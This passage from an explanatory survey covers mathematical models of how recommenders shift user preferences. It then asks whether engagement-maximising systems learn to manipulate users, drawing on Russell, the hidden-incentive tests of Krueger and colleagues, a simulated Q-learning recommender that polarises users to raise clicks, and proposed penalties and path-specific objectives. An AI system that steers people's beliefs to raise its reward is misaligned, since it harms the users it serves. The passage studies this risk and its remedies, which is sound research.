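Here s is surprise, which depends on how far the current rating lies above or below an average of earlier ratings, with recent ones counting most. The sign in front of v is plus if the item was better than expected and minus if it was worse. (This follows the description in the paper. The printed formula for s subtracts in the opposite order.)

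Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to return to a baseline, π̄, after a change:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(π̄ − π(t))

The recommended item does not appear in this rule at all.

Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay bounded under any mixture of the three, because each step moves the preference to a point between its current value and an item, the opposite of an item, or the baseline. They find it implausible that interest could be unbounded, as the model of Jiang and colleagues predicts. The models differ less in the clicks they predict, since infinite interest in Jiang and colleagues' model means only that the user almost always clicks. Curmei and colleagues also doubt any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content, but a user in their own mere-exposure model does this when the recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating.

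In their simulations, two users can respond very differently to a recommender that always shows the top-rated item. Under mere exposure, the user's preference converges to that item and stays there, whereas under conditioning it rises and then collapses. A pleasant surprise moves the user's preference towards the item, so the next rating is higher, which is another pleasant surprise. Eventually the user's expectations reach the ratings, and a slight disappointment moves the preference away from the item. Ratings now fall faster than expectations, so every showing disappoints the user further, until they have almost no preferences left. Once expectations have fallen too, another item can surprise the user and the cycle starts again.

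The patterns were much the same when the simulated recommender knew the user's preferences exactly, so they come from the rule for how those preferences change, not from errors in the system's estimate. The patterns also offer a way to test the rules, since mere exposure predicts fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while conditioning predicts cycles. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such cycles in the psychological literature and did not test either prediction on a recommender's data.

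The assumption about how tastes change also affects how to read a platform's statistics. For users whose tastes never change, the softmax rule gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's estimated taste has just moved. For users whose tastes follow the mere-exposure model, it beat the softmax rule on both measures by leading their tastes in circles, which a platform tracking engagement and variety would record as an improvement.

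The evidence for the three effects is uneven. In one mere-exposure experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people rated the proportions of invented products, and each additional showing raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the display drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain was only 0.03. Much of the other research on mere exposure uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. The evidence for conditioning is further removed from a feed because it comes largely from experiments on animals and concerns behaviour. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to preferences is their own assumption.

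### Boredom

As evidence for hedonic adaptation, Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which enjoyment, rated on a 100-point scale, fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into a song, by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings of a painting, and by 4.5 points in the three days after students stuck a sticker on an everyday object. People liked each thing less after more exposure to it, which is satiation, or boredom. Satiation depends on what the person has just seen, whereas the formula for hedonic adaptation gives the same result whatever the feed contains. The experiments therefore support the boredom models at least as well as the formula.

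Boredom is negative feedback, because each play of a song lowers the user's interest in it. In a hypothetical case, interest in a song halves each time it plays and recovers half of what it has lost in each round without it. If a system plays only one song, interest falls from 1 towards 0. If it alternates two songs, interest in each settles at two thirds just before it plays, and with three songs in rotation it settles at six sevenths. A system that always plays whichever of two songs interests the user more will alternate them without being told to offer variety, because each play makes the other song the better choice. Under reinforcement, where each play raises interest, the same rule would narrow the feed to one song.

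Psychological evidence supports both positive and negative feedback. People found images of products more attractive after seeing them repeatedly, but enjoyed paintings less. The effect may depend on the kind of item and the time between viewings, so neither result can be assumed to hold for tastes in general.

### Towards what one likes and away from what one dislikes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They take the rule from models of political polarisation. The user's preference p and the item q are arrows of length 1, so their tips lie on a sphere. The user's affinity for the item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite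 directions. One showing changes the preference to

p + η·(p·q)·q

and the model then rescales the result to length 1. If p·q is positive, the arrow turns towards the item. If p·q is negative, it turns away.

When a system keeps showing the same item to a user who likes it, each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η. This rate comes from Dean and Morgenstern's proof; the stated result gives a slower one. With η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.2 rises to 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and over 0.99 after 50. An affinity of −0.2 falls towards −1 at the same speed.

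To maximise ratings, the system then only has to find one item that the user likes slightly and keep recommending it. In the example, total ratings fall about 12 points short of those for a perfect feed, whether the system runs for a hundred rounds or a million. Starting with the best-matched item reduces this loss but doesn't change the long-run ratings. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a system has found what its users originally wanted.

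If each user receives the closest available item, tastes gather around the items and people who differed slightly become the same, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. Earlier work by Hązła and colleagues, which Dean and Morgenstern build on, shows that the same kind of users polarise without personalisation. When they all see the same content, they split into two opposite camps, even if the content is chosen at random.

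Dean and Morgenstern then set the recommender another goal, which is to keep the user's preference close to where it began. Always showing the closest item fails, because the preference moves all the way to it. A suitable random mix can succeed. If αᵢ is the probability of showing item qᵢ, the average effect of the mix depends on the matrix

M = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …

and the preference converges to the direction that M stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The designer has to choose probabilities that make this the user's original direction.

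Suppose a user likes football and cooking equally, and the system shows two videos half the time each. One is mostly football with a little cooking, the other is the reverse, and they lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's preference. M then stretches by 0.75 along the original preference and by 0.25 across it, so a user who strays tends to come back. But if the only videos are pure football and pure cooking, 45 degrees to either side, M stretches by 0.5 in every direction. Nothing brings the user back, and a chance run of football leaves them keener on football. In this model, preserving a balanced taste requires both a balanced feed and items that combine the two subjects.

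The guarantee also requires the user to become less sensitive over time, or else the preference keeps fluctuating. The system must also know the original preference, which it can learn only by showing items that change the user's preference. Dean and Morgenstern set out conditions under which the system can still recover the original from the user's reactions.

### What does an unwelcome article do?

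The rules differ most over content that the user dislikes. If a person with an opinion of 0.8 sees one article at −1, mere exposure with γ = 0.1 lowers the opinion to 0.62. The anchored rule gives the same figure if 0.8 was also the initial opinion. Under biased assimilation with η = 0.1, the opinion moves away from the article, to 0.83.

A third possibility appears in Davidson and Ye (2025), *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, where the effect of a video depends on how much of it the user watches:

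x(t+1) = λ·[w·z + (1 − w)·x(t)] + (1 − λ)·x(0)

Here z is the video's position, w is the share watched, and λ is the user's susceptibility, set to 0.9 in the main simulations. The share watched is 1/(1 + e^(−5xz)). The person at x = 0.8 watches 98% of a video at +1 but under 2% of one at −1, so the video at −1 moves their opinion only to 0.77.

Adding opposing articles to a feed therefore moderates users' opinions under the first assumption, has little effect under Davidson and Ye's, and hardens opinions under biased assimilation. Simulations can't show which remedy would work, because the modeller's chosen rule for how opinions change determines the result.

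Davidson and Ye's formula is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of how people influence one another while remaining attached to their initial opinions. They cite extensive empirical support for that model, but it was developed for influence between people, and they set the weights in their own simulations by hand.

### Users who notice and cut back

In all of these models, the user takes whatever the feed offers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let people respond to their own drift by clicking less. A click moves the opinion by an anchored rule, as in Rossi and colleagues' model. Without a click, the recommended item drops out:

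new opinion = (α × initial opinion + β × current opinion)/(α + β)

The user then drifts back towards the initial opinion. In the main simulation, α is 0.25 and β is 0.2, which leaves a weight of 0.55 for the recommended item. The user starts at −1, and the platform always recommends +1.

A user who clicks every time ends with an opinion of 0.375, on the other side of the issue. A user who halves their clicks in each successive block of eight rounds soon stops clicking and returns to −1. A third, adaptive user checks their opinion at the end of each block and, if it has moved by 0.1 or more, makes three fewer clicks in the next. With these numbers, the adaptive user settles at two clicks in every eight rounds.

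Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score each user by the enjoyment from clicking minus a penalty for drift in preferences. If each click is worth 1, and enjoyment and avoiding drift count equally, the user who always clicks scores about −0.19, the one who quits scores 0, and the adaptive user scores 0.12. The platform loses three quarters of the adaptive user's clicks.

In each block, the adaptive user's opinion swings from about −0.99 to 0.32 after two clicks, then returns during the six rounds without a click. The check takes place only at the end of the block, so the opinion looks steadier than it is. The recovery follows from the assumption that opinions return to their starting point when people stop clicking. If a change persisted after exposure ended, as in a model with hysteresis, cutting back would stop further drift but would not reverse the earlier change.

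In a follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users click with some probability and also listen to their friends. Each time a user's drift exceeds a tolerance, their probability of clicking falls permanently. If the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's initial opinion, that probability eventually goes to zero. The platform can still affect the user through friends who keep clicking. With the weights from the earlier simulation, a user at −1 who never clicks and listens only to friends at 0.375 would move to about −0.39.

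Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people report adjusting what they consume because of how recommenders respond. These surveys support the idea of an active user, but not the particular rule or its parameters. Someone who avoids a video to keep similar ones out of their feed may be trying to influence their recommendations rather than their own opinions.

### Other choices in a model

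Dean and colleagues classify these models by style (the discipline they draw on), granularity (how fully they specify the user's behaviour), mathematical complexity, and measurability (how far real data can reveal the quantities in them). They argue that a simple model is useful for anticipating possible effects on society, while monitoring a real platform requires a measurable one. They find that most existing models help with anticipating effects or designing remedies, and few help with monitoring.

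The way a model represents preferences rules out some outcomes, whatever rule it uses to update them. If preferences are points on a line from cooking to football, nobody can become fonder of both. Dean and Morgenstern place preferences on a sphere, where every preference vector has length 1, so a person's interests can change direction but can't all fade. The collapse into general boredom that Curmei and colleagues found under conditioning therefore couldn't occur in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

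The equations also don't specify how long a round lasts. The anchored user moves about 90% of the way from 0.2 to 0.6 in ten rounds, which would take a few minutes if a round is one short video, or most of a year if it is a month of use. The experiments on songs and paintings measured changes within a minute or so, and these may have little to do with how a taste forms over years.

A model with many users must also assume how their opinions are distributed at the start. Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users and content at 21 positions over 1,000 rounds, and repeated each setting 50 times. When most opinions began near neutral and the recommender relied heavily on past engagement, opinions spread apart by about 34% on their measure of polarisation. When the population began in two camps, the camps moved closer together, probably because the rule takes averages, so people near the ends of the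 scale have little room to move outwards. The same platform with the same kind of user can therefore raise or lower polarisation, depending on where people start.

In work by Lanzetti and colleagues that Mollabagher and Naghizadeh build on, recommendations influence each person's opinion, but the overall distribution of opinions can stay the same. For example, if everyone at 0.2 moved to −0.2 and an equal number moved from −0.2 to 0.2, an opinion poll would show no change.

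### Can behaviour logs reveal the right rule?

None of the weights in these simulations was fitted to records of a recommender's users. Fitting even a simple rule is difficult because different causes can produce identical records.

The anchored user's opinion goes 0.2, 0.28, 0.344 and so on towards 0.6, entirely because of the feed. A second user, whom the feed doesn't affect, has a baseline of 0.6 but starts at 0.2 for some unrelated reason. Through hedonic adaptation, this user recovers a fifth of the remaining distance to the baseline in each round, so their opinion follows exactly the same path. No amount of data from this constant feed can show whether the feed caused the change.

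Changing the feed would distinguish the two users. If the recommender switched to articles at −1, the first user would move towards −0.4 and the second would stay at 0.6. Real feeds change largely in response to the user, so a change in the feed may be a result of a change in taste as well as a cause. Only changes made at random avoid this problem.

A log records clicks rather than opinions. Under Rossi and colleagues' click rule, a change in opinion from 0.2 to 0.28 raises the chance of clicking on a favourable article from 60% to 64%. To detect that difference reliably, an analyst would need about 2,300 responses before the change and another 2,300 after it, but one user supplies only one response per round. Pooling many users can provide enough responses, but it requires assuming that they all change in the same way.

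Many systems also use the same clicks to infer descriptions of their items. Curmei and colleagues warn that changes in users' tastes can bias those descriptions. If people gradually come to like cooking videos more, the videos may appear to have improved in an analysis that treats taste as fixed.

Dean and colleagues cite a test by Leqi and colleagues in which the data violated the simplest assumption, standard in bandit models, that the rewards from recommending an option follow a fixed distribution. But reinforcement, satiation and anchoring all predict some violation, so telling them apart takes data that cover a long enough period for their predictions to differ. For researchers without access to a real platform, Curmei and colleagues suggest carefully designed small-scale user studies.

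## Does maximising engagement give a system a reason to change its users?

Most of the recommenders described so far pick whatever suits the user now, and any change in taste is a side effect. A system could also change tastes because the change itself brings in more clicks. The two look alike from outside, because the user's tastes change and engagement rises in both cases. But in the second case, a better optimiser will tend to find more effective ways to change tastes, including ways its designers never thought of.

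### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for such an incentive in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the way for a system to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for items that people like to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and concludes that these algorithms have already helped to revive fascism. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) quotes the passage, accepts that this could happen in principle, and asks for evidence that it is happening now.

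Predictable preferences can help a system get more clicks because it chooses what to show. A user who clicks on half of all football videos and half of all cooking videos will click on 50% of the feed whatever mix of the two it contains. A user who clicks on 90% of football videos and 10% of cooking videos has the same average interest in the two, but will click on 90% of a feed that shows only football. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a person who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

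The argument needs three premises:

- What the system shows can move a user's preferences, and some of the preferences within reach yield more engagement than the present ones.
- The system's objective counts later responses as well as the next one.
- The training process can find a policy that makes use of this, despite noise and delay.

In Russell's case, the designers asked only for clicks, and the system can change users' preferences without anyone intending it. *Influencing Bandits* (2024), by contrast, derives the best policies for a recommender whose stated goal is to shift a population's preferences, as an advertiser might want.

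### An example with two rounds

Suppose a system will show a user two videos, and the user starts out clicking on 60% of cooking videos and 40% of football videos. Showing a cooking video doesn't change these rates. Showing a football video raises the chance that the user clicks on the next football video to 90%.

| First video | Expected clicks, round 1 | Expected clicks, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
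| Cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 (cooking again) | 1.2 |
| Football | 0.4 | 0.9 (football again) | 1.3 |

A myopic system, which counts only the next response, shows cooking, while a long-horizon system shows football because it loses 0.2 clicks now but gains 0.3 later. If a click in the second round counts for a fraction γ of a click in the first, football has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, that is, when γ > 2/3.

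For a different user, football has no effect, but a cooking video raises the chance of a click on the next cooking video to 80%. Both systems show cooking twice and get 1.4 clicks on average. The user ends up keener on cooking, just as the previous user did, but both systems would have shown cooking even without that effect.

We can tell the two cases apart by asking what the system would show if its choices couldn't affect anyone's taste. The second user would still get cooking. The long-horizon system would switch the first user from football back to cooking, so it had chosen football because of its effect on that user's taste.

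### A short horizon can leak

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding only the next click is a less reliable way to remove the second premise than it seems. In principle, a system rewarded this way should have nothing to gain from changing its users.

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learning system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users want, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. It has an incentive to do so whenever the change would improve its performance. They call the incentive hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. A myopic objective is supposed to keep the incentive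 hidden, but doesn't remove it.

They built two tests simple enough that a revealed incentive ought to show up in behaviour. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that counts only the current round should therefore defect every time, for an average of −½, even though constant cooperation would average 0. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because it gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances, as the long-horizon recommender does when it shows football first.

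The other test is a prediction task with two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes all variation from the other in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but lowers the next round's error by 1 if the other number has a variance of 1.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only the current round, but in large populations the learners often failed. Those that happened to cooperate were in a better position when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them.

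Failures occurred even when the outer loop compared scores after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so in any given round cooperators tend to score 0 and defectors −½. Selection by score therefore favours cooperators, even without looking ahead. The same correlation caused failures in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward for each action. With no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

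As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners from one copy of the environment to another, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner in that copy. This method, which they call context swapping, brought cooperation close to normal levels in most settings.

It did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever topic the system ranks first, and users who like the top article visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. Accuracy alone speeds up drift, as it did in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training still caused more change. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training,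 because people with narrower interests are easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the drift.

A company can also create an outer loop. Suppose engineers train several rankers to predict the next click, run each on a random group of users for two months, and keep the one whose users return most often. This selection favours any ranker that happens to make users easier to retain, even though none of the rankers plans ahead. The search is much weaker than population-based training because it compares only a few candidates.

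### A recommender that polarises its users first

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, so a long-horizon learner takes later rewards into account as well as immediate ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) raises the concern that a recommender trained this way will manipulate users' opinions to get more engagement later.

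A causal influence diagram can represent the problem as a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions through the state of the world to its reward. The designer intended some of the paths, such as the one from a good recommendation to a click, but another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and reward. The system's data doesn't include those opinions. Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but probably only the first would click on an article about federal politics.

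Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if influencing opinions along that path would raise the expected reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This formalises the question about the football videos.

In their simulation, the system shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Each time the system shows this user a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't exceed 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists don't change.

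A Q-learning recommender went through three phases with the left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed them left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, though the users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half showing left-wing articles to users who now leaned further left. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, and the centrist user got centrist articles. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of user that were not used in training.

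Changing the user in this way produces more clicks overall. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing articles would take the strong-left user from 40% to the limit of 75%. Those seven would get 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 articles about 17, for a total of roughly 18, compared with 12 from showing thirty left-wing articles to an unchanged user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude baseline, which recommends at random for ten articles and then sticks to the source with the best record. It performed about as well as the learned policy. They see this as a further concern, because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But the baseline also polarises the user, because about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side.

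The result depends on the assumption that an unwelcome article drives people further towards their own side, for which Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research on social media users. Under the mere-exposure rule, the article would pull them the other way, and the second phase would lose clicks both at the time and afterwards. So the simulation is evidence for the third premise, that an ordinary algorithm can find a way to influence users without having it programmed in. It is weaker evidence about commercial systems, because the simulated problem is tiny and Kasirzadeh and Evans chose an algorithm that provably converges to the best policy.

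### Predicting the shift and penalising it

If designers could predict how a recommender would change people, they could reject it before anyone used it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict these changes from ordinary logs.

They train a neural network on records of what the system showed and what each user chose. The network reads a user's history and estimates their preferences at the next step. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so they convert it into a predicted choice and compare this with the user's actual choice. The conversion assumes users pick items by the softmax rule, with each item's value to the user as its score. Once trained, the network can simulate the user's response to a new policy. The policy proposes some items, the network predicts which one the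 user picks, the pick is added to the history, and the cycle repeats for as many steps as the designer wants to look ahead.

The designer must then decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid a direct answer and instead name some changes they regard as fairly safe, so that anything far from these counts against the policy. One safe course is for preferences to stay where they began. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the course that preferences would take under a recommender that picks at random. If x is the item the user picks, the penalised objective adds up, over all rounds,

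u·x + ν₁·(u₀·x) + ν₂·(n·x)

where u stands for the user's current preferences, u₀ for their initial ones and n for the natural ones, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two safe courses. To score well, an item has to appeal to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with a random feed.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The users choose more consistently around 80 degrees and especially around 270 degrees, so engagement is easier to get there. The table gives the value of the items users picked, judged by each set of preferences. (The totals are Carroll and colleagues' own and differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.)

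| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users ended up picking had no value by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe courses. Carroll and colleagues call the drawback slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, a drop that a company would probably notice.

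Those figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. The researchers also trained a penalised recommender using only logs, and it did almost as well, with a true total of 15.52. The learned model was less accurate for the unpenalised system, whose total it estimated at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. This error made the worst policy look much less harmful than it was, but the model still ranked the policies in the right order.

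A random feed is also an odd standard for what is natural. In the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, a catalogue that is mostly football would make "natural" preferences drift towards football. The penalty applies equally to changes the user would welcome, such as a growing taste for opera.

The experiment has the same limit as the user-tampering simulation when used as evidence for Russell's claim. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

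### Taking the incentive away

A penalised system still has a reason to influence preferences, because keeping them near the approved course improves its score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that reason altogether. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include a person's political beliefs.

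A recommendation can affect a user's future clicks along several paths. The user may come back more often because the service was good, or may come to like different things. A path-specific objective counts the first effect and leaves out any effect that works by changing the user's preferences. To calculate it, the designer simulates the future but replaces the user's preferences at each step with the ones they would have had after some default recommendation.

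In the two-round example, suppose the default leaves the user's tastes at 60% for cooking and 40% for football. Showing football first now scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, because the calculation ignores the new interest in football. Cooking scores 1.2, so the system shows cooking. If the user later takes up football because of a friend, the system can start its next calculation from the new tastes and recommend football. Kasirzadeh and Evans had objected that a simpler proposal, a fixed model of the user's preferences, would become outdated in this situation.

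Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent fetching ice cream. The long route earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them. Under the path-specific objective, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. A recommender with this kind of objective could likewise benefit from a change in taste that it had caused unintentionally.

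When Farquhar and colleagues tried the objective in Krueger's simulated news recommender, users' interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Their interests still drifted because the simulated users become more interested in anything they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method is therefore safe only if influence that the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. In their example of an unstable case, the articles that interest a person most, given their present views, may also radicalise them. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend those articles. Users with self-reinforcing interests, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues, are also unstable in this sense.

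In practice, the designer also has to decide which parts of the user are delicate and find a way to observe them. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect the objective requires, so calculating it depends on a simulation or further assumptions about how users change.

### How far ahead do real recommenders look?

All of these experiments use simulated users that the modeller made manipulable. In zdgroff's thread, the sceptics offer a simpler explanation for extreme content on real platforms, which is that people click on it straight away. A system that optimises only for the next click would recommend it too, and users might become more extreme as a result. One commenter guesses that training would have selected the same system even if extreme content did not make people more predictable.

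zdgroff adds that changing people is hard, so any gain from doing so would be lost in the noise and outweighed by the gain from simply showing people what they already like. A new channel may also bring in more clicks because the user hadn't known about it, without any change in what they want.

The argument from noise is stronger for a ranker that learns from individual histories than for a company that compares whole systems. In the example with two rounds, an experimenter would need about 640 users in each group to detect reliably that showing football first gets 0.1 more clicks than showing cooking first. With 12 million users in each group, the same test could detect a difference of less than 0.001 clicks. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, ran a test of that size from April to June 2025. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that ranking images partly by whether people would return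 to them later raised clicks on those return visits by about 1%.

Several deployed systems now count users' later responses, which is easier to check than whether they change people. In 2019 Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, said of a YouTube algorithm called Reinforce, "We can really lead the users towards a different state" (Ditum, 2019, *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*). Reinforce was meant to widen users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. Changing preferences was therefore a means to engagement, though the intended change was towards variety rather than extremes.

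*RecoMind* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a policy that looks one step ahead, in a test with 40 million users of a video platform. Reinforcement learning raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The system maximised engagement only within a single session, which leaves little time for lasting changes in taste.

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou trained a recommender on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a two-month test on a fifth of the platform's short-video users in late 2024. Compared with the existing system, the new recommender raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a platform of that size, the retention gain represents many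 users. Both gains are small as a measure of influence, since they include everything the longer horizon achieved, whether by changing users' tastes or by choosing videos better.

A system can also take long-term results into account without planning a sequence of recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that uses early signals to predict how much time people will spend on a newly released show over 60 days. In a live test, it appears to have shifted recommendations towards shows that later kept their audience. The method may just be a better way of finding good shows.

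Pinterest's main approach in 2026 is similar. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write that reinforcement learning remains difficult to deploy, because it needs a great deal of data and has to choose among an enormous number of possible actions. They instead give each image credit for what the user does afterwards in the same session, in what they call a "rabbit hole" of related images:

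R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's first later action, such as a save or a download, r₂ is the value of the second, and γ reduces the credit for actions further in the future. Pinterest uses rewards of this kind in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

A ranker trained on such a reward doesn't plan, but it could still choose football in the example with two rounds. In past records, football videos would be followed by more clicks, and the ranker would add those clicks to football's score. It can also credit an image with later saves that it didn't cause, because people who save many images after opening one may already have been keen that day.

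The ranker is credited only for what happens within a session, but the choice of what to reward can serve a longer-term aim. Wang and colleagues studied people who had visited on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, to find which behaviours preceded a rise to at least three days a week for the next two. Deep exploration and saving were among the best predictors, so the researchers made them rewards and then used live tests to check whether people came back more. This places a ranker with a horizon of minutes inside an outer loop with a horizon of weeks. Other companies are refining the same kind of test. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Huawei for estimating a user's remaining lifetime value from a short experiment.

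So the second premise now holds at least in part for several large platforms, which weakens the reply that rankers only predict the next click. The reported results provide much less evidence about the first and third premises, because they measure engagement, not taste. A system with a longer horizon can raise engagement in harmless ways, such as saving a good video for later or stopping before the user gets bored.

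zdgroff proposed giving one group of people a recommender, keeping it from another, and then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. A platform could adapt this by giving one random group a long-horizon ranker and another a myopic one for several months, then showing both the same random selection of items. If Russell is right, the clicks of the long-horizon group should be easier to predict.

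## Does the pull come from the platform or from the users?

A recommender whose objective rewards changing users still needs users who respond, and users may narrow their own feeds even when the objective offers no such reward. Explanations of narrow or extreme feeds can be top-down or bottom-up. Top-down explanations attribute the pattern to the platform's objective, design or owner, while bottom-up explanations attribute it to the choices of users and creators, without anyone aiming for it.

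The disagreement resembles an older one about technology in general. Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Scholars of the social shaping of technology argue that people's interests and institutions influence which designs get built and how people use them. The two disagreements don't match exactly, because if X's managers decide how much a reply counts, the cause is top-down, but people are also shaping the technology.

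### The case for the platform

The company decides what its ranking model maximises, which feed opens by default and how many points each response earns. It can change everyone's feed at once, while a user can do little beyond changing their own. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube altered its recommender in 2019 and claimed that this cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. If YouTube's figure is right, viewing fell faster than users' tastes could plausibly have changed by themselves.

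The order of a feed also matters in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a simulation in which large language models play 13,835 users. Over 20 rounds, the simulated users read real posts from Twitter/X and could like, repost, comment or follow. The researchers, some of them at Meta, tried adding verified news, moving it up the feed and attaching a celebrity's name to it. All three increased engagement with news, and moving it up the feed had the largest effect.

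A feed can also lean one way whatever the user does. We Demain's *Quand les algorithmes façonnent le débat politique* (2026) describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok and X that the Finnish innovation fund Sitra commissioned. Researchers ran 24 fictitious accounts of young people in France, Finland and Romania. Of the political posts these accounts saw, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. Even accounts that showed interest only in left-wing content saw more posts from the right. The ranking could be the cause, but the researchers note that right-wing posts may simply circulate most. The sample is also small, with 24 accounts spread over three countries and three platforms.

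Some critics hold the platform responsible even if users' demand is the main cause. The blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) compares platforms to fast-food chains, which sell people what they want but design it to exploit their appetites. This argument is about blame and doesn't show what would happen if the ranking changed.

### The case for the users

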